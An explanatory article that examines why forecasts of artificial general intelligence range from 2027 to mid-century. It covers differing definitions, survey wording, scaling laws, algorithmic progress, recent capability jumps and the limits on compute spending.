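# Why AGI timeline forecasts diverge: scaling, AI-assisted research and autonomous agents

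## What do AGI forecasts predict, and how far apart are they?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several of the largest technology companies are trying to build it. Serious forecasts of when anyone will succeed range from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond. This is partly because forecasters disagree about the technology, but they also use "AGI" to mean quite different events, and some made their forecasts before a run of surprising results in autumn 2026.

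### How developers build and run today's models

Most current forecasts concern the large neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are learned in training rather than written by hand. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model receives text or other data and predicts what comes next. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual continuation and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After training on trillions of words, the model has broad knowledge and a good command of language and code, but little skill at carrying a task through to the end.

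Models gain much of that skill through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. This works most smoothly when a computer can check the result, such as a mathematical answer or a program that must pass a set of tests, because developers can then run huge numbers of attempts without a human grader. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Tasks such as running a shop or choosing a research programme have no such automatic check, and much of the disagreement about AGI dates comes from that difference.

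Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scaling means improving models with more compute, data and parameters while the methods stay broadly the same. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time it runs. A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers usually does better on hard problems, so its ability depends partly on how much inference compute its user is willing to buy.

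An agent is a model run in a loop by ordinary software, which developers call scaffolding. The software gives the model a goal, lets it use tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, feeds the results back and repeats, perhaps for hours, with little human input. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) counts scaffolding as one of four drivers of recent progress, along with pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute. He predicted in March 2025 that all four would keep working through 2028, and in October 2026 he judged that they had so far.

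### How to read a forecast

Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years rather than predicting a single one. Their median is the year by which they think AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. The forecasting website Metaculus combines the predictions of about 1,900 people on when "general AI" will arrive. On 26 October 2026, the combined forecast had a median of 8 November 2030, with a 25% chance of arrival before March 2028 and a 25% chance of arrival after October 2036 or never.

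The range is lopsided, with its early end less than three years before the median and its late end almost six years after. Most AGI forecasts have this shape because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could be delayed by decades. The skew makes the median later than the mode, the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and 7% in 2031, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The mode is 2028, but the median is 2031, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Two newspapers could accurately report this forecast as "AGI most likely in 2028" and "AGI expected in 2031".

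Some forecasters give only the probability of AGI by a single date, such as a one-in-three chance within a year. The median of such a forecast could be two years away or fifteen years away.

### What the forecasters mean by AGI

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that "different people are talking about different things." *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the time until somebody builds a system with given abilities, the time until it has some effect in the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the course of events. Even forecasts of ability alone differ widely in how capable a system must be to count.

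The least demanding milestones concern only AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of increasingly demanding milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Such a system might be mediocre at law or medicine. The highest milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

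The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) consists of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's definition of AGI, which is unusually exact. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

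For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues, on behalf of the research group AI Impacts. They used two definitions, both of which include physical work. High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

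Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, sets a test with four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, reviews AGI forecasts in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and says the test may be too strict, because robotics lags behind, and also too lax, because it leaves out long projects and new scientific insight. A system could pass the test and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

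Individuals tend to define their terms more loosely. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, gives his meaning as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which is easier to reach. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel forecasts "superintelligence", which he uses in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the same word for systems much better than humans at almost everything, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a date for "full automation" in a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, published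 in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

The table sets out what each of them expects. Ranges in brackets cover the middle half of the distribution.

| Forecaster | When asked | Event | Forecast | Proviso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
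| AI Futures Project: Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Longer if labs or governments limit the pace |
| Paul Christiano, speaking to Patel | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Developers do not slow down |
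| Dwarkesh Patel: Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | None given |
| Demis Hassabis, as reported by Kanchwala | October 2026 | AGI | Two to three years | None given |
| Metaculus | 26 October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | None |
| Metaculus | Early December 2026 | General AI, including robotics | April 2030 | None |
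| Ege Erdil, speaking to Patel | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None given |
| LEAP superforecasters: Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| LEAP experts: Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050 (2039 to 2065) | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
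| AI researchers: Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines better at all tasks | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| AI researchers: Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines better at all occupations | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | None |

### How much of the spread is wording

The last two rows are close to a controlled experiment, because Grace and colleagues surveyed one pool of 2,778 researchers and assigned many of the questions at random. The forecast for all tasks is based on 1,714 answers and the forecast for all occupations on 774. The two groups have no obvious reason to hold different views about AI, yet their forecasts were 69 years apart. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

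Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, though they point to two differences in presentation. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. And before the question about occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of the hardest case first may well lead people to give later dates. 80,000 Hours wonders whether respondents had in mind jobs such as the priesthood, where people will want a human, but both questions included an instruction to ignore that kind of advantage. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* treats the two questions as one and pools the answers, which gives 2073. A report of what AI researchers think could therefore give 2047,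 2073 or 2116.

Even within the question about tasks, the form of the answer affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave a year for each fixed probability, and the others gave a probability for each fixed year. Although both groups had the same definition, those who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, around 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, around 2057.

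The LEAP date is a forecast of when more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, which could come later than AGI itself. Someone who expects a qualifying system in 2040 and five years of argument about it should answer 2045. The panel's first survey, in 2025, also asked panelists to predict the panel's views. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would pick each description as the best match. The Institute then presented the average shares as probabilities. Critics objected that a forecaster who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" will write 30% however sure they are of that estimate, so the number does not reveal a probability. They also thought the "slow" description already assumed a lot of progress. The Institute changed how it reported the result. The 2026 question, which produced the AGI date, avoids the main objection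 because panelists gave a probability and a year.

LEAP's median date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of arrival is about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), which would put the median in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but headlines that give 2050 overstate the panel's confidence.

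Whether a forecast includes physical work explains less of the spread than one might expect. LEAP leaves physical work out entirely, but its median is some twenty years later than the median on Metaculus, whose question includes a robotic condition. Other things equal, including physical work should make a forecast later, and the robotic condition probably does add time to the Metaculus forecast.

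The proviso about slowing down matters more. The AI Futures Project and Christiano describe what happens if developers carry on at full speed, though both want them not to. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that date out. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so the median moves past 2027 even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed. The Metaculus and LEAP questions have no such condition, so forecasters there have to allow for regulation, war and a collapse in funding.

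### Forecasts from before and after autumn 2026

Both large surveys of experts predate the evidence from October and November 2026 that changed many people's views. In October, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. In early November, after three months inside Anthropic, the independent AI evaluator METR reported that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically.

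In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters, gave a 50% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November the whole team thought it likely in 2027. Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Hassabis said three to five years in June and later shortened this to two to three. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but finds their timing odd, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published much the same about their own pace.

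Nobody knows what the LEAP experts would answer today. Survey results can change quickly. The date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Forecasts can also move in both directions. The Metaculus median for general AI was April 2030 in February 2025, moved later to October 2033 by that autumn, and was back at April 2030 in early December 2026. Over those 22 months, the expected wait shrank from about five years to a little over three.

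In January 2025, AI company leaders were forecasting AGI in two to five years, often without clearly defining it. 80,000 Hours notes that they have reason to talk up their own work, but also that they see the next generation of systems before anyone else. Todd found that their forecasts for the following 18 months were only a little too optimistic, while most other groups had underestimated progress.

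### What remains when the definitions match

Top-Expert-Dominating AI sets a higher bar for skill than LEAP's AGI, because it has to beat the top experts and not merely the 90th percentile. Yet the AI Futures Project gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the median LEAP expert, even assuming AGI arrives this century, gave LEAP's AGI a 25% chance by 2039. The cost limit, the wait for agreement and six months of news explain some of this gap, but surely not all of it.

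Other comparisons hold the definition fixed. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters, using the Metaculus definition in 2022, gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, used the same definition and gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts, so part of the gap again comes from when they were made. Timing doesn't explain the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who answered the same question in the same conversation. They estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion (very fast progress caused by AI improving AI) would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and Erdil put it at 10 to 20%.

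Most of the remaining disagreement comes from three questions. The first is whether current deep-learning methods can reach general capability. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, but doubts that this will make them dramatically different in nature. The second is whether AI can speed up its own research enough to matter, on which Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree. The third is how far autonomous agents will move from well-defined tasks to whole jobs. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR's findings bear only on the automation of AI research. A company could automate all its research and still lack the data to train models for work outside AI, where goals are vague and feedback is slow.

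## Does making models bigger and training them longer still make them more capable?

The case that current methods will reach general capability has three premises:

1. Capability has risen predictably with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.
2. Developers can keep increasing effective compute for some years.
3. Capability will keep rising with it until models can do nearly all cognitive work.

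Further growth in effective compute depends on chips and money, and current methods may be unable to learn some abilities. The claim about the past has the best support of the three claims. However, the predictable improvement has been in how accurately models predict text, which is much more loosely related to what they can do.

### What the scaling law predicts

Researchers call a model's prediction error its loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain the calculation. From the first three words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.3 for 10%. Averaging this loss over a large body of unseen text gives the pretraining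 loss, also called log-perplexity.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

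DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 for it, made up of a floor of 1.69, 0.08 from the limited number of parameters and 0.16 from the limited data. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times as many of each. The predicted loss then falls to about 1.86, and another tenfold increase in compute brings it to 1.81. Each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the remaining loss above the floor, so the predicted loss keeps falling, but each further step takes ten times as much compute as the last.

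These constants are now out of date. They describe one family of models and one dataset, and better methods change them. Developers had been building models too large for their data, an expensive mistake that the formula corrected. DeepMind's earlier Gopher model, for example, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99 for nearly the same compute as Chinchilla. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 partly because it cost little until training runs became huge.

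### Why lower loss does not say which abilities will appear

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks loss is the core measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He also published the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's private code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At those losses, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

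A reader couldn't tell from those percentages that the last step would bring new mathematics. Loss is an average over every token, most of them routine, so the few that determine whether a proof works barely affect it. Small gains in accuracy can also have large effects on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 0.5% of its attempts. At 98% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99.5% it finishes 78%. Loss could therefore fall smoothly while the ability to finish the task seemed to appear suddenly.

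Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but a forecast of that kind doesn't specify which ones. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss. This is a gap in the scaling argument, because developers can use the formula to estimate the loss a larger training run will reach, but AGI forecasters need to know what a model with that loss can do.

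### Where the recent gains came from

The four drivers of recent progress are pretraining, later training, agent software and inference compute. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and agent software lets it apply the knowledge. Better algorithms can improve any of the four, so algorithmic progress is not a separate driver.

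Loss measures only pretraining, so it helps to separate pretraining from everything that comes afterwards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares the two in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The capability scores in the table, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. On Epoch's own scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) are 20 points apart.

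| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text far better than the other OpenAI models and scored ten points more than GPT-4o. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4o but scored 22 points more. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. Some of it must come from inference compute, since o1 and o3 write out long reasoning before they answer. The two effects are hard to separate because they arrived together. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* adds that the evaluation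 settings differed between models, so a gap of two or three points means little. Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that inference scaling mattered less than many people believed.

Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the later rate, it would drop from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months.

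Capability scores have not accelerated by anywhere near a factor of seven. One likely explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. A pseudonymous commenter in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) says it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The break also coincides with a model that the company's president described as two years of research arriving at once. If OpenAI was catching up, a steep fall in 2026 would be expected after a long flat stretch, and would be weak evidence about the rate in 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used a small sample of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

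### Better algorithms or more computing power?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates how much of the progress came from better methods. This required a common scale, because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years and few old models have been tested on the new ones. The paper uses a statistical model that gives each AI model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score. It can compare two models that share no benchmarks through other models that overlap with both, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never met. The paper then combines the ability scores with estimates of training compute. According to Epoch AI's summary, the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

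Training compute for notable models has also grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses figures from the research organisation Epoch AI. Multiplying this by the rate of algorithmic improvement gives growth in effective compute of about 26-fold a year. Better algorithms account for about 55% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, although the estimates for compute and algorithms cover different periods and sets of models.

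Kaplan goes further. He wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 9.4 × 10^26. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. Even so, some models that advanced the frontier took under 10^26 operations to train, so a forecast of AGI based only on the size of training runs would have missed much of the progress in 2026.

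Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, mainly because they measure different things. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues found a threefold gain a year from 2012 to 2023, counting only pretraining. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the gain for 2023 to 2025 at 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. It measured how quickly developers can reproduce, with less compute, an ability that somebody else has already reached. That is easier than reaching it first, partly because a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. Critics objected that the estimates for individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to tens of thousands-fold, and that newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks. The sixfold figure is more relevant to forecasts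 of the frontier.

Gains from algorithms are also hard to separate from gains from compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that saves only 10% of the compute at 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. If somebody discovers it and then scales up, a study will count the fourfold gain as algorithmic, although most of it needed the larger run. Developers also need chips to test new ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in compute, so a slowdown in that investment would slow algorithmic progress too. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures show that a given amount of compute now achieves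 far more, but they don't show that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### The faster trend since 2024

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier models improved at a roughly constant rate from 2022 until 2024, and at a faster constant rate afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the rate increased by 90% in April 2024. Epoch also found that growth in METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, sped up by 40% from October 2024.

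Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to early data on four measures of capability and scored each curve on how well it predicted the following months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so a forecaster cannot infer a precise growth rate from the data, let alone whether it will keep rising.

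The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models taking that test have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on these conditions. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for the test, so it could have missed a real change. The other three measures draw mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up is well established for such work but uncertain elsewhere.

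In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, disputed the popular claim that the whole field accelerated in 2024 and again in late 2025. Looking at each company separately, he found that OpenAI's pace of improvement had roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's had roughly doubled once, in late 2025. Each company led the field after its own speed-up, so the frontier is moving about twice as fast as before, rather than four times as fast. He suspects that both doublings came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. Others credit Anthropic's speed-up to its use of AI in its own research. The cause matters for timeline forecasts because companies can adopt a new training method only once, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve.

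### Two predictions of a wall

In November 2024, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A month later, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said at a leading AI conference that pretraining in its current form would end because there is only one internet to learn from.

This describes OpenAI's pretraining quite well. Loss figures published two years later confirm that pretraining had barely improved since GPT-4 and would not improve much for another year. But it was wrong as a forecast of capability, because o1 had already shown another way to make models more capable and the index was rising faster than ever. OpenAI's pretraining then improved sharply in 2026, so it had probably stalled for reasons particular to the company rather than because the method had reached its limit.

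Pessimism returned in autumn 2025. Wiblin recalls that reasoning models seemed to generalise less than people had hoped, that agents were too unreliable to use, and that the public saw GPT-5 as a flop although it was exactly on trend. In interviews with Patel, researchers argued that AI could not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable or learned continually from experience, as people do. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" in October and thought making them work would take another decade.

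Two months later Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, and tens of thousands of programmers found that they could leave it to complete substantial projects alone. As far as Wiblin can tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning or any of the other supposed blockers. He attributes the improvement to more data, compute and reinforcement learning, which reduced the error rate at each step until long chains of steps began to succeed, as in the 50-step example. This is strong evidence against the view that coding agents needed a new kind of architecture. It is weaker evidence about jobs with unclear goals and slow feedback, which the sceptics also had in mind.

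### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company's models had risen steadily for two years on its own version of the capabilities index, but Mythos brought about six months' worth of progress in two or three months. Over the next two months, Anthropic developed it into Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and in Wiblin's interpretation, progress returned to its earlier rate.

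Wiblin thinks the jump came from the model's size. Mythos was probably a new model trained from scratch, rumoured to have about five times as many parameters as the previous Claude Opus. At the historical rate, a fivefold increase in training compute takes about thirteen months, so Anthropic may have brought forward progress that would otherwise have come later. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also infers a fivefold increase from the model's price. He adds that Anthropic had been behind on the index and may partly have been catching up. Neither a larger model nor catching up would make later progress faster. Todd reported that Mythos appeared to be on trend on Epoch's own index, which would make the jump look smaller still, but a reader pointed out that this estimate was just converted from Anthropic's scores and so was not independent evidence.

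Others see the jump as the start of a steeper trend. Todd considered two explanations, though he thought both less likely. Models might be learning general planning skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, or they might already be making their developers much more productive. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous commenter redrew a chart of the scores that METR published in November, which include models Anthropic had not released. The points fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, but poorly with a return to the old rate after the jump. This is more evidence than the two models, released two months apart, that Wiblin relied on in July, but there are still few points. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*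 (2026), so outsiders cannot settle the matter from the chart.

Kaplan's December charts include another unreleased model, from November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), its loss is far lower than its predecessors' and its capability score is clearly above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Wiblin had predicted a jump like this each time a company trains a new largest model, but a steeper trend would also produce one. If size alone explains the jump, Anthropic's progress should slow again in early 2027, while it refines this model and before it trains a larger one.

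## How long can computing power and spending keep growing?

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. AI developers could expand that fast partly because they started small and could take chips, electricity and engineers from other uses. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) expects such rapid growth to become much harder between 2028 and 2032, because AI will already be using a large share of the world's supply of these resources. If AGI has not arrived by then, he still expects it eventually, but after a "slower grind".

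### Why a slowdown splits the forecasts

If a developer's training compute grows 4x a year from 2025 to 2030 and 1.5x a year afterwards, the first thousandfold increase will take until about 2030 and the second until about 2047. The number of years each increase takes is log(1,000) divided by the log of the yearly growth factor, which is 3/0.602, or about 5 years, at 4x and 3/0.176, or about 17 years, at 1.5x.

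Nobody knows how much compute AGI needs. Suppose a forecaster assigns 10 percentage points of probability to AGI arriving during each further tenfold increase in compute. AGI then has about a 6% chance of arriving in any given year while compute grows 4x a year, and about a 1.8% chance once growth falls to 1.5x. This slowdown moves the forecaster's median arrival date from 2033 to 2041.

This is why many forecasters expect AGI either by about 2030 or much later. They concentrate probability in the years of fast growth and spread the rest thinly over later decades. The argument doesn't imply that AGI by 2030 is likely, and in this example the chance is 30%.

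### How much of the world's compute is left to take

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute then in operation. If their compute grew 4x a year while the world's grew 3x, their share would increase by a third each year, rising from 20% to 47% after three years and 84% after five.

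More recent figures make the limit look closer. In late October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that new computing capacity had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. At that rate, companies growing 4x a year would go from 20% of the world's supply to all of it in under three and a half years. In practice they would reach the limit sooner, because Google, Meta and many others want the same chips. Some of this competition is already between AI developers. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for up to $15 billion a year, which gave it more computing power without adding to the world's total.

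Once the leading developers have as large a share of the world's AI compute as they can get, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that to keep it growing at 4x a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's world output, and $64 trillion in 2033. Nobody could pay for that unless AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

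Total AI computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. When it grows 2.5x a year, about 60% of it is less than a year old. Chips have also improved, so the same money has bought roughly 30% more computing power each year. With flat spending and no old chips retired, the total would grow about 1.8x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third. The 1.5x in the example above is therefore roughly what flat spending would produce.

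Financial analysts expect something close to that. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is that the largest data-centre owners will spend $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and then between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. But these forecasts have a poor record. Wall Street's estimate for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

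### Chips, memory, power and data

Spending is still rising fast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, and the four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion for the year. The table compares that growth with what depends on it and what supports it.

| Quantity | Yearly growth | Source |
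|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| New AI computing capacity worldwide | 2.5x | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Capital spending by the four companies | 1.84x | Fitzgerald, October 2026 |
| Operating cash flow of the four companies and Oracle | 1.23x | Epoch AI, to early 2026 |
| Machines that print advanced chips | 1.2x | Wiblin, July 2026 |

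The figure in the last row is the hardest to change, because these machines are among the most complex devices anyone makes. If their number grows by only 20% a year, most of the growth in AI compute has to come from better chips and from production lines that used to serve other customers. The shortage is already raising prices. Compute had been getting about 30% cheaper each year, but the rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026.

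Memory is a growing part of the problem. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Memory also limits how many agents can run at once. Epoch estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33–171 million agents based on frontier models, or billions based on efficient open ones.

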